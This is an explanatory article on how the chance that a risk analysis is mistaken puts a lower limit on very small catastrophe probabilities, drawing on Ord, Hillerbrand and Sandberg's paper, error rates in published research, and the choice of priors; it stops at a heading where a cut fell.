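# The chance that a risk analysis is wrong as a lower limit on very small catastrophe estimates

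## What a reported probability leaves out

Some catastrophes, such as the destruction of the Earth by a particle collider, have never happened, so their probability can't be estimated by counting past cases. Physicists who assess the collider risk have to reason from theory and indirect evidence, and the probability they arrive at is usually tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that the reasoning in any such assessment may contain a mistake, and that the chance of a mistake may be much larger than the reported probability. That chance can keep a reader's own probability of the catastrophe above a certain level, however small the published figure.

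Ord and his two colleagues, who worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, begin with a report that puts the probability of a potential catastrophe at one in a billion. They call it naïve for a reader who finds nothing wrong with the report to adopt that figure, because the people who wrote it can make mistakes that neither they nor the reader notice. Among a billion arguments that all looked watertight, many would probably have a hidden flaw. The report gives the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound, but the reader wants the overall probability, which also takes into account the chance that the argument is wrong.

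### The equation

Probability theory has a notation for this difference. The conditional probability P(X|A) is the probability that X is true, assuming that A is true. Let X be the statement that the catastrophe occurs and A the statement that the report's argument is sound, so that ¬A ("not A") means the argument is unsound. The report gives P(X|A), but the reader wants to know P(X).

If the catastrophe occurs, it occurs either with the argument sound or with the argument unsound, and never both. The two probabilities therefore add up to the whole:

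P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A) times P(A), and the same holds with ¬A in place of A. Substitution gives the equation on which Ord and colleagues build their case:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A).

The quantities on the right are these:

- P(X|A) is the reported probability, the figure in the report.
- P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound.
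- P(¬A) is the error probability, the chance that the argument is unsound. It equals 1 − P(A).
- P(X|¬A) is the residual probability, the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

Few scientific theories are exactly true, so Ord and colleagues ask only that a theory or model be adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features of the system at the precision the question requires. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many problems but clearly inadequate for the orbitals of electrons. An argument is sound if its theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. In a forecast of an asteroid impact, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model consists of the measured positions, velocities and masses, and a choice of which other planets to include. The calculation derives a probability of impact from these. A failure in the theory, model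 or calculation makes the argument unsound, but its conclusion may still be true, since a calculation that contains an error can still come close to the right answer.

An argument is either sound or not, so giving it a 99.9% chance of being sound expresses a degree of belief. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), describes the relevant sense of probability as roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. In his example, an empty cave is unsafe in this sense for anyone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Similarly, a harmless collider can carry a risk for people who have only a fallible argument that it is harmless.

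### One in a billion becomes one in a million

Ord and colleagues put numbers into the equation. The report's figure is 10⁻⁹, one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, and the reader's best estimate of the chance that it is flawed is one in a thousand, so P(¬A) = 10⁻³ and P(A) = 0.999. The reader also thinks the catastrophe highly unlikely even if the argument fails, and sets P(X|¬A) at one in a thousand too. Then

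P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The result is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. Both one-in-a-thousand figures are assumed for illustration. How often risk analyses fail is an empirical question, and the probability of a catastrophe when they do is even harder to estimate.

Suppose there are a billion reports of this quality, each on a different hazard and each putting the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. On the assumptions above, a million of them rest on a flawed argument, and about a thousand of the hazards they cover end in catastrophe. The other 999 million reports are sound, and about one catastrophe is expected among the hazards they cover. So about 1,000 of the roughly 1,001 catastrophes involve hazards whose reports were flawed.

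Ord and colleagues write that if the catastrophe did occur, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion event. With their numbers, the chance that the argument had been flawed would be 10⁻⁶ divided by 1.001 × 10⁻⁶, or about 99.9%, even though the reader was 99.9% confident in the argument before the event. Nearly all of the reader's risk therefore lies in cases that the report's analysis did not cover.

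### The floor, and a common misreading of it

Neither part of the sum can be negative, so P(X) can never be smaller than the part that comes from unsound arguments:

P(X) ≥ P(X|¬A) P(¬A).

The product on the right is the lower limit, which is one in a million in the example. Better physics that reduced the reported probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would barely change the reader's probability unless it also made a flaw less likely or less dangerous. Analysts often choose the most pessimistic inputs that the data allow, to be on the safe side, but this raises only P(X|A). If the theory is wrong in a way nobody suspects, it is wrong for those inputs too.

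The floor on the risk is the error probability multiplied by the residual probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of error therefore does not imply a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and reading it that way overstates the risk a thousandfold in the example. When the security writer Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract on his blog (*Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, 2009), a commenter called Randall illustrated the point with a pink unicorn. If he publishes a paper to show that no pink unicorn will impale him, and one paper in 10,000 is wrong, there is a 0.01% chance that his proof fails. The chance of impalement is far lower, because a failed proof of safety is no evidence that unicorns exist. Another commenter, corvi42, answered that this holds only if the reasonable alternatives to the failed theory also make the event about as improbable, which nobody can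 know without examining them. That condition is easy to grant for unicorns, but it needs a separate argument for collisions at energies where theory is uncertain.

The error probability alone sets an upper limit. Since no probability exceeds one, P(X) cannot be larger than P(X|A) + P(¬A). A reader who accepts the one-in-a-thousand error rate but knows nothing about the residual probability can say only that the chance of catastrophe lies between almost nothing and about one in a thousand. A post about the Large Hadron Collider on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, says that the true chance of disaster "will be much higher than the stated odds" because the underlying theory might be wrong. That follows only with some view about the residual probability. With a reported 10⁻⁹ and an error probability of 10⁻³, the lower limit exceeds the reported figure once the residual probability passes one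 in a million. That threshold is low, but something as implausible as a unicorn would still fall below it.

### "Impossible", and where the correction matters

Experts quite often conclude that a catastrophe is impossible, without giving a probability. In the notation above, they have shown that P(X|A) = 0, meaning that the event cannot happen if everything in their argument is right. The first term of the sum is then zero, and only the second term, the floor, remains. A reader who keeps the one-in-a-thousand values for the other two quantities still gets an estimate of one in a million, almost the same as if the experts had reported one in a billion.

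The correction hardly matters when the reported probability is larger. In the table, the error probability and the residual probability are both 10⁻³, and only the reported probability varies.

| Reported probability | Reader's overall probability | Share that comes from the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% | 0.001% |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 50% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% |
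| 0 ("impossible") | 10⁻⁶ | 100% |

Ord and colleagues illustrate the contrast with an increase of 0.001 percentage points, which doubles a reported 0.001% but raises a reported 10% only to 10.001%. They do not multiply the reported figure by its weight, P(A). Including that weight slightly lowers the 10% in the table, because the residual probability is below 10%.

That small fall bears on an objection which Ord and colleagues take up themselves. Doubt about an argument, the objector says, makes the answer more uncertain, but it could just as well push the probability down as up. The equation can be rearranged to show when it does which:

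P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)].

The reader's probability is higher than the reported one exactly when the residual probability is also higher than the reported one, so the objection is right for an arbitrary risk. Ord and colleagues reply that they are concerned with reported probabilities so low that practically any residual probability will be higher, and that the correction lowers the estimate when the reported probability is extremely high. "Practically any" is a judgement about the cases people worry about, and it is reasonable when the reported figure is one in a billion and the subject is poorly understood.

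The correction's importance also depends on the stakes. It adds only a one-in-a-million chance, which can be ignored for a house fire. For an event that would kill a billion people, it amounts to a thousand expected deaths, which is why Ord and colleagues confine their advice to risks that combine low probability with very high stakes.

Risk analysts can partly correct their reported figure for the chance that their argument is wrong. They can allow for the failure of one step by offering a different route to the same conclusion, and Ord and colleagues encourage them to do so. But the corrected figure would come from a new and longer argument, which might itself be flawed, and assessing that possibility would require a further argument, so someone outside the argument always has to judge how far to trust it.

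Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning also applies to their own paper, *Probing the Improbable*. They suppose, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reported probabilities at face value. The reader's probability in the example is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. This is a tenth of the one in a million that their method gives, but still a hundred times the reported one in a billion.

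### Where the argument came from

This worry predates the equation. In 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was about to run a new collider, and physicists had used astronomical evidence to set upper limits on the chance that it would destroy the Earth. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, examined their arguments as a self-appointed devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000). He observed that researchers routinely drop a hypothesis that has at best a 1% chance of being correct, and that science would move much more slowly if they did not. But when the task is to exclude a global catastrophe, he considered even a 10⁻⁶ probability of error "far from negligible, indeed alarmingly high". He concluded that to establish that the probability of catastrophe is below some limit, one needs at least the same level of confidence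 in every hypothesis on which the limit depends.

Kent's rule is stricter than the equation requires. It makes no allowance for the chance that the Earth survives even though a hypothesis is false, so it in effect treats the residual probability as if it might be 1. This is a defensible starting point for a critic of a safety case, since the people who rely on the limit should have to argue that a failed hypothesis would be harmless. Kent (2003) repeated the complaint in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, where he found it difficult to see how the published limits could be meaningful without some idea of how much confidence the assumptions deserve.

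At about the same time, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made a similar point in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). He noted that experts have made mistakes before and that a rational decision-maker should allow for more of them. For a non-expert, he wrote, the possibility that the experts are wrong may well be the largest part of the risk of a complex technology. He meant this partly as a defence of members of the public whose fears exceed the official estimates, but he did not quantify the possibility of expert error.

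Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg formalized the argument in *Probing the Improbable*. The preprint dates from 2008, the year the Large Hadron Collider was due to start, and the *Journal of Risk Research* published the final version in March 2010. The paper separates the probability that an analysis is wrong from the probability of catastrophe if it is wrong, so that each can be argued on its own evidence, which Kent's rule had not allowed.

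Many later readers met the argument through Bostrom, who restated it in a paragraph of his 2013 article and redrew the original paper's diagram. He writes P(X) for the small probability that a scientific analysis yields, where Ord and colleagues write P(X|A), but his argument and hedges are the same. The chance of a hidden crucial flaw "may easily be much greater" than the calculated probability, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw "may be fairly high". In that case, most of the risk may lie in the uncertainty of the assessment. Bostrom thought that this happens often with low-probability, high-consequence risks, especially those involving new technologies, complex social processes or poorly understood natural phenomena.

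## How often risk analyses turn out to be wrong

The one-in-a-thousand error probability in the earlier example was an assumption. Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so they looked at related kinds of work, such as scientific papers and hospital prescriptions. How much that evidence shows about a risk analysis depends on what kinds of mistake the analysis can contain and how many of them would change its result.

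### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values that go into a model, such as the mass of an asteroid, and model uncertainty is doubt about which model to use. An analyst can vary the inputs and run several models, but neither exercise exposes a mistake that the analyst doesn't know about. The models can all be wrong if they rely on the same faulty theory, and a programming error can remain whatever inputs the analyst tries.

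Ord and colleagues therefore give each of the three conditions for a sound argument its own probability. With T for adequate theories, M for an adequate model and C for correct calculations, the laws of conditional probability give

P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C|M,T).

A person can do the sums correctly on a false assumption, so Ord and colleagues treat C as independent of the other two:

P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C).

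The probability that the model is adequate remains conditional on the theory being adequate, because scientists build models from theories, and an inadequate theory makes an adequate model less likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that the three factors are 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%. Their product is 98.4%, so the error probability is 1.6%, almost exactly the sum of the three chances of failure. Most of it comes from the weakest factor, which has a 1% chance of failure. Cutting the theory's chance of failure from 0.1% to 0.01% would lower the error probability only to 1.5%, so a reader who trusts the physics completely may still have good reason to doubt the analysis.

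Treating C as independent is a simplification. A hurried team may build a poor model and also make arithmetic errors. Mistakes would then cluster in the same papers, and the chance that a given paper has none would be somewhat higher than the product.

### Kelvin, Castle Bravo and a lost spacecraft

In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and its conduction of heat to estimate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. His range allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, but the accepted figure today, about 4.5 billion years, is roughly a hundred times its upper end. Kelvin had left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about, so Ord and colleagues classify his mistake as a failure of theory. They add that the same omission today would be a failure of the model.

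Radioactivity only partly explains Kelvin's error. In 1895 the engineer John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, objected that Kelvin had modeled the Earth's interior as a solid that transfers heat only by conduction. If heat moved more easily deep down, the Earth could be far older than Kelvin estimated. Perry's criticism of the model required no new physics.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 is a clearer case of a failed model. Its designers at Los Alamos were specialists in a hard science who knew that the stakes were high, but they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, which produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron, and treated lithium-7 as practically inert. But the fast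 neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 as well, which released more tritium and caused more fusion. Ord and colleagues loosely call this the "decay" of lithium-7, which is a stable isotope, but they are right that the designers understood the relevant theory and had left a reaction out of their model.

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of a calculation error. Control software from the contractor Lockheed Martin used Imperial units, while the NASA software that received its output was written for metric units. The theory of spaceflight was sound, but the calculated effect of the thrusters was wrong by a factor of about 4.5.

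During the war, physicists on the American atomic bomb project had to work out whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, a catastrophe on the scale that Ord and colleagues have in mind. The essayist Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, whom a colleague asked to check the arithmetic. It seemed correct to Hamming, but he could not vouch for the formulas for how readily oxygen and nitrogen nuclei capture particles, because no experiment could reach the energies involved. The colleague replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics. In the notation above, Hamming's check could raise P(C) but not the other two factors.

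In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord writes that of the two major thermonuclear calculations physicists made at Berkeley that summer, "they got one right and one wrong". The correct one found that the atmosphere would not ignite. Two calculations are too few to yield an error rate, and people remember cases like Castle Bravo because they went wrong. Estimating how often arguments fail requires also counting the arguments that held up.

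### The evidence in the 2008 paper

Ord and colleagues begin with retractions, which are journals' formal withdrawals of published papers. They use figures from *How many scientific papers should be retracted?* (Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues, 2007), a study of a large database of biomedical articles. The raw retraction rate was 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, or about one paper in 16,000. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between 0.001 and 0.01 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted, and conclude that their one-in-a-thousand example was "rather optimistic".

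Retractions have become much more common since then. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that journals retracted 14,717 of the 24.5 million papers that the biomedical index PubMed listed from 1999 to 2022. That is 6.0 in 10,000, roughly ten times the earlier raw rate. An analysis by the journal *Nature*, which IFLScience reported in *10,000 Research Papers Were Retracted In 2023, Breaking Annual Records*, put the rate for papers published in 2022 above 0.2%. A report by the US National Academies put the rate at less than 0.22% for any single year, according to UA.News' *National Academies call for faster corrections or retractions of scientific papers*.

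Much of this increase has little to do with honest mistakes. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (Li, 2025) attributes it largely to low-quality and fraudulent papers, and a single publisher, Hindawi, retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023 over compromised peer review. Ord and colleagues set fraud aside and cited a study in which 62% of retractions came from unintentional error. *Misconduct and not error is the source of most retracted papers*, in Scientific American, reports a later and larger study of 2,047 retracted life-science papers, in which about 67% of retractions were due to misconduct and only 21% to error. Applying that 21% to the PubMed rate gives about 1.3 honest-error retractions per 10,000 papers. This figure is rough because the two counts cover different periods, but it is well below one in a thousand. Retractions therefore support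 the higher figure only when combined with the statistical model, or with the reasonable assumption that most serious mistakes never lead to a retraction.

Ord and colleagues used hospital data to estimate how often calculations go wrong. Across several studies, staff made drug-chart errors in 1.2% to 31% of cases, with a median of about 5% of administrations. Between 15% and 40% of the errors concerned the dose, which gives an overall dose error rate of 1 to 2%. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check, but Ord and colleagues doubted that they are many orders of magnitude better, and considered a 10⁻³ chance of a mistake per simple calculation not unreasonable. This figure is an informed guess, because a nurse can give the wrong dose without doing any arithmetic, for example by misreading a label, and error rates on a ward at night are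 a poor guide to those in a physics department.

Even small error rates add up over a long calculation. If each of 100 steps has an independent 10⁻³ chance of a slip, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. One of the collider safety arguments needed around 30 steps. Computers prevent some slips, but they also introduce new ones. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, and a bug in Java's standard search routine that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only in very large lists. Such bugs are a particular worry in catastrophe research, where people often run code under extreme conditions that nobody has tested.

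Their last figure comes from *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers* (García-Berthou and Alcaraz, 2004), which found that about 11% of statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. Many papers print a test statistic with the P value calculated from it, which is the probability of data at least that extreme if there is no real effect. García-Berthou and Alcaraz recomputed the P values and found that 21 of 181 in *Nature* and 7 of 63 in the *British Medical Journal* did not match the printed ones. Most of the mismatches were probably rounding or copying errors. Of the 27 errors they could assess, only one would have changed a result from significant to nonsignificant.

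Monwhea Jeng's *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* (2006) pointed out that three of the 21 errors in *Nature* came from one column of one table, which gave 0.001 where it presumably should have given "less than 0.001". Jeng also found a much worse mistake in the study itself. García-Berthou and Alcaraz had based their other main result, about the last digits of published statistics, on a test for continuous data, although digits are discrete. With a correct test the effect was no longer significant. This error went unnoticed for two years, even though the study had attracted wide press attention and contributed to new statistical guidelines at the *Nature* research journals. The 11% figure still stands, but the errors it counts are mostly harmless slips.

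### Checks that looked for errors directly

Mathematics is a useful test because its arguments are unusually explicit. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2022) examined 84 reviews by the algebraist George Bergman, who read papers more carefully than most reviewers do. In 28 of the reviews, a third, Bergman had reported what Lamport judged to be a serious error, and in 11 the result itself was incorrect. Among the first 51 reviews, which Lamport studied more closely, eight papers had incorrect results, two of them because they relied on other papers that Bergman had already found to be wrong.

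The sample is small and comes from one reviewer in one field, and Lamport had to judge which mistakes were more than misprints. He is reassured that he got the same count for the first 51 reviews when he repeated it about 25 years later, but he admits that he settled one borderline case so that the numbers would agree. Mathematicians' informal guesses vary widely. Gwern reports one guess that 1% of papers are flawed and another, passed on by Lamport, that about a third are. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals and found that they value peer review because it "adds a bit of certainty", but do not think it guarantees correctness.

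Language models can now check papers in bulk. For *From Euler to Today* (2025), the mathematician Igor Rivin ran an automated system over, by his count, more than 37,000 mathematics papers. The system attempts its own proof of a paper's theorem, compares it with the paper's proof, and labels the result, for example "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong". The error rate was 11.4% in dynamical systems, 9.6% in numerical analysis, 6.1% in category theory and 3.6% in a partial sample of geometric topology.

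These rates deserve little weight. Rivin gives no measured rate of false alarms. In category theory, the model got 8.5% of theorems wrong according to the system's own verdicts, which is more than the share of papers the system faulted. The system flagged seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler and marked four of them as "both wrong". The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The counts in its table add up to about 49,000 papers, but its conclusion gives over 65,000, and the error rate in category theory is 6.1% in one place and zero in another. The zero apparently comes from an earlier stage of the work, since Rivin's first abstract reports no errors in 93 papers from that field.

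Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, tested their checker more carefully. They used the language model GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculations, in 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper. In 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, it flagged a potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader.

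The researchers examined 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. That rate may not hold for papers in general, because the people who confirmed the flags had also built the checker, and every paper in this test had at least one flag for a substantive mistake. The researchers also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them, so there may be more mistakes than it flagged.

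Risk analysts also rely on measurements, whose stated uncertainties may be wrong. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), compared historical measurements of constants such as the speed of light with later values and found that physicists had repeatedly stated uncertainties that were too small. David Bailey, in *Not Normal* (2017), compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. If errors followed a bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by at least five standard errors about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found such disagreements up to 100,000 times more often. An analyst who gets a one-in-a-billion figure from the far tail of a bell curve therefore relies on the part of the curve that fits actual errors worst.

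### DNA evidence

In a few fields, one can estimate the chance of a mistake as well as the reported probability. When a forensic laboratory matches a suspect's DNA to a crime scene, the expert may tell the court that the probability of an unrelated person having the same profile is one in a billion. This random match probability is based on the frequencies of genetic markers in the population and assumes that the laboratory tested the right samples and read them correctly. Laboratories sometimes switch or contaminate samples, and proficiency tests, in which the organizers know the right answer, give some idea of how often.

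William Thompson, Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken, in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (2003), combined the two. If r is the random match probability and f is the chance that the laboratory reports a match between profiles that actually differ, then the chance of a reported match with someone who did not leave the sample is

r + f(1 − r).

With r = 10⁻⁹ and an illustrative f = 10⁻³, the sum is almost exactly 10⁻³, a million times the figure the court heard. Testing more genetic markers reduces r but barely changes the sum. Jonathan Koehler, who studies how jurors handle such evidence, argued in the 1990s that a random match probability can mislead a jury when the chance of laboratory error is much larger.

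Even if a test's false-positive rate is one in a thousand, a suspect who matches can have a much higher chance than that of being innocent. Suppose that before the test the odds were 1,000 to 1 against the suspect having left the sample, as they might be if the police found him by searching a database. A match multiplies the odds in favour by about 1,000, which leaves them even. If the random match probability were the only source of error, they would be a million to one in favour. Thompson and his co-authors stress that a given laboratory's true error rate is often unknown. Laboratories carry out many tests, so someone could measure it, but no such series of trials exists for an analysis of whether a new collider could destroy the Earth.

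### Flaws that change the answer

A paper can contain errors and still reach a correct conclusion, so counting papers with errors doesn't show how many have wrong conclusions. Gwern collected anecdotes about mathematical mistakes and concluded that flawed proofs mostly have true conclusions. Editors preparing the collected papers of the mathematician David Hilbert found so many errors that Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting them, but only one paper needed major changes to its theorems. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal of mathematical reviews, reportedly said that most new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were plain wrong.

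Lamport's count supports the same conclusion less strongly, since 11 of the 28 papers with serious errors had incorrect results. It's also doubtful that risk analysts reach correct results despite errors as often as mathematicians do. Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a theorem before proving it, such as worked examples or its fit with other results. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, told Gwern that he saw no such "nose for truth" in risk assessment, perhaps because the field is messy and spans several disciplines. Analysts also get no feedback that would teach them to tell a risk of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻⁶.

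Studies differ greatly in the gap between the share of work with any flaw and the share with a flaw that matters. For psychology, the figures below come from *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, and the right-hand column counts articles with a "gross" inconsistency, one that may affect whether a result is statistically significant.

| What the researchers checked | Any flaw | Flaw that changes, or might change, a result |
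|---|---|---|
| 84 mathematics papers (Lamport) | 33% | 13% |
| 2,500 AI papers (Bianchi and colleagues) | 99.2% | 24% to 36%, by venue |
| 16,695 psychology articles | 49.6% | 12.9% |
| 244 statistical results (García-Berthou and Alcaraz) | 11% | 0.4% |

A reader can use either column for the error probability, provided that the residual probability refers to the same kind of flaw. Let F mean that the argument contains some flaw, and W that it contains a flaw that changes the answer. A harmless flaw leaves the reported probability about where it was, so nearly all the extra risk comes from W:

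P(X|F) P(F) ≈ P(X|W) P(W).

If a flaw that changes the answer brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, Lamport's proportions give a floor of 0.13 × 10⁻³, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, on the narrow definition. The broad definition raises the error probability to a third, but only 11 in 28 flaws matter, so the chance of catastrophe given a flaw falls to 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ and the product is again 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Counting every flaw while treating each as serious would overstate the floor by a factor of 2.5 with Lamport's figures, and by a factor of about 27 with those for statistical results.

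Ord and colleagues' definition of a sound argument makes this mistake easy. It allows harmless simplifications in the theory or model but requires correct calculations, so read literally it excludes an argument with even a harmless rounding slip. A reader who uses a rate of 10⁻³ per calculation should either lower it to leave out harmless slips or choose a lower residual probability.

UA.News reports that a National Academies panel considers it inappropriate to resist a retraction on the ground that a flaw in one part of a paper leaves its overall conclusions intact, because a problem in one part can raise doubts about the others. A flaw in a risk analysis is also a reason to suspect further mistakes, since a team that made one may have made more. But the reader still has to judge how likely it is that one of those mistakes changes the answer.

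The direct checks suggest that more than one in a thousand ordinary published papers contain a flaw that changes a result. A safety report on a possible global catastrophe usually gets far more attention, which should lower the figure, but nobody has measured by how much. Castle Bravo and the statistical error that Jeng found, which lasted two years, are reasons not to assume that attention alone lowers it by several orders of magnitude.

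## How likely the catastrophe is if the analysis is wrong

Counts of mistakes in published work give a rough idea of the error probability. The residual probability, which is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, cannot be estimated this way because nobody has a collection of failed safety analyses of world-ending hazards to check for disasters. Ord and colleagues consider it the hardest part of their equation to estimate, and say of the collider case that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it.

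The value chosen for the residual probability matters a great deal. Only this value varies in the table. The reported probability stays at 10⁻⁹ and the error probability at 10⁻³, as in the original example.

| Residual probability | Floor | Reader's overall probability | Multiple of the reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 500,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1,000 |
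| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 |

Two readers who agree about retractions and arithmetic slips can therefore still differ by a factor of 250,000. A reader could remove the floor only by setting the residual probability to exactly zero. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in *Infinite Certainty* (2008) that a person with such certainty about something can never change their mind about it, whatever they learn.

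Toby Ord put an early version of the argument in a blog post in April 2008. Anders Sandberg, later his co-author, responded in his own post, *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008). He agreed that estimates which assume known physics are the wrong kind for an experiment meant to test that physics, but said it wasn't clear what the right kind would be. The most common answer since then has been to use the prior, the probability one would have given before hearing the argument.

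### Back to the prior

The blogger Scott Alexander explained this rule with an election in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). Suppose FiveThirtyEight, a website that predicts elections from polls, builds a model that gives the incumbent a chance of more than 999,999,999 in a billion, and a reader knows nothing else about the race. Alexander would be much less confident than the model's figure, because more than once in a billion times, a political scientist builds a hopelessly flawed model, a programmer writes a bug that ruins the results, or someone swaps the two candidates' chances when publishing them. In any of these cases the model's output is worthless, and the reader should give the incumbent about a 50% chance, as they would have without the model.

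Here X is the incumbent's defeat, the model's estimate is 10⁻⁹, and the residual probability is 0.5. If the chance of a ruinous mistake is one in a thousand, the chance of defeat is 5 × 10⁻⁴, as in the first row of the table. Alexander notes that incumbents in the US Congress win about 90% of the time. Using 10% as the residual probability lowers the chance of defeat to 10⁻⁴, which is still 100,000 times the model's estimate.

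If the residual probability is about equal to the prior, the floor becomes

P(X) ≥ P(¬A) × prior.

A single argument can therefore reduce the prior by a factor of at most 1/P(¬A), however small its estimate. Alexander applied this limit to estimates of one in 3 × 10²² and one in 10²⁵ for the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world. He wrote that someone who is 99% sure of an argument can let it cut the probability by a factor of at most 100. If the probability of error is 10⁻³, the limit is a factor of 1,000, so one argument can lower a reader's estimate to one in a billion only if that estimate started at one in a million or lower.

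Alexander's most extreme example comes from an online discussion of creationism. Someone put the odds against a living cell assembling by chance at 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one, and took these as the odds that God had created it. Alexander thinks the arithmetic is probably right, but it gives the probability that a cell forms completely at random in the way the calculation assumes. The writer treated this as the probability that life could arise without God, and so left out the chance that his calculation didn't apply to the question.

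The rule holds exactly only if a flawed argument would have reached the same reassuring conclusion whether or not the hazard was real. An arithmetic slip may well meet that condition, since it has nothing to do with how nature behaves, but a failure of theory may not. If physicists' theory breaks down at collider energies, the unknown physics responsible might also make the collisions dangerous, and the residual probability would then be higher than the prior. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *When Not to Use Probabilities* (2008) was fairly sure that current theories are wrong somewhere, because they are inconsistent with one another, but thought it much less likely that they are wrong in just the way that would let a collider destroy the Earth. That is a reason for a low prior, but it doesn't show that a failure of theory would leave the prior unchanged.

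### The lottery ticket

Some tiny probabilities need no correction. Alexander's second case is a lottery with a billion players, one of whom is called Bob. Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and it stays there even if the reader has misunderstood how the lottery works. Someone may have fixed the draw, for example, but there is no more reason to think they fixed it for Bob than for any other player. The residual probability is therefore also 10⁻⁹, and

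P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

Ord and colleagues accept that estimates of low probabilities can be reliable. They cite Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below 10⁻⁶.

The two cases differ in where the small number comes from. The lottery has a billion equally likely winners, only one of whom can win, so Bob's chance was one in a billion before any analysis. The election has two possible outcomes, neither very unlikely at the start, so its one-in-a-billion figure comes entirely from the model. If the model is worthless, there is no other reason to think the probability is low.

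Alexander notes in a footnote that the lottery commissioner might decide that everyone is a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. If that counts as winning, and the chance of it is greater than one in a billion, then it accounts for most of Bob's chance of winning. Bob's low residual probability depended on there being exactly one winner, which would not be true in this case.

Like the election, the destruction of the Earth by a collider has two possible outcomes, but hardly anyone would start at 50%. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* (2008), "anders", suggested a way to choose a prior. He said people seldom get their error rate below 0.5% per statement or action unless a system forces them to check repeatedly. So without other evidence, he argued, a prior much below one in a thousand is overconfident for any event, however unlikely it seems. Evidence such as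 what physicists know about cosmic rays would justify a lower probability. He admitted that priors chosen in near-total ignorance are "always going to be odd and silly".

His figure is better read as an upper limit. Wrongly dismissing something as extremely unlikely doesn't mean that the Earth will be destroyed, so treating the rate of such errors as the prior would again confuse the chance of error with the chance of disaster.

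### Errors in the other direction

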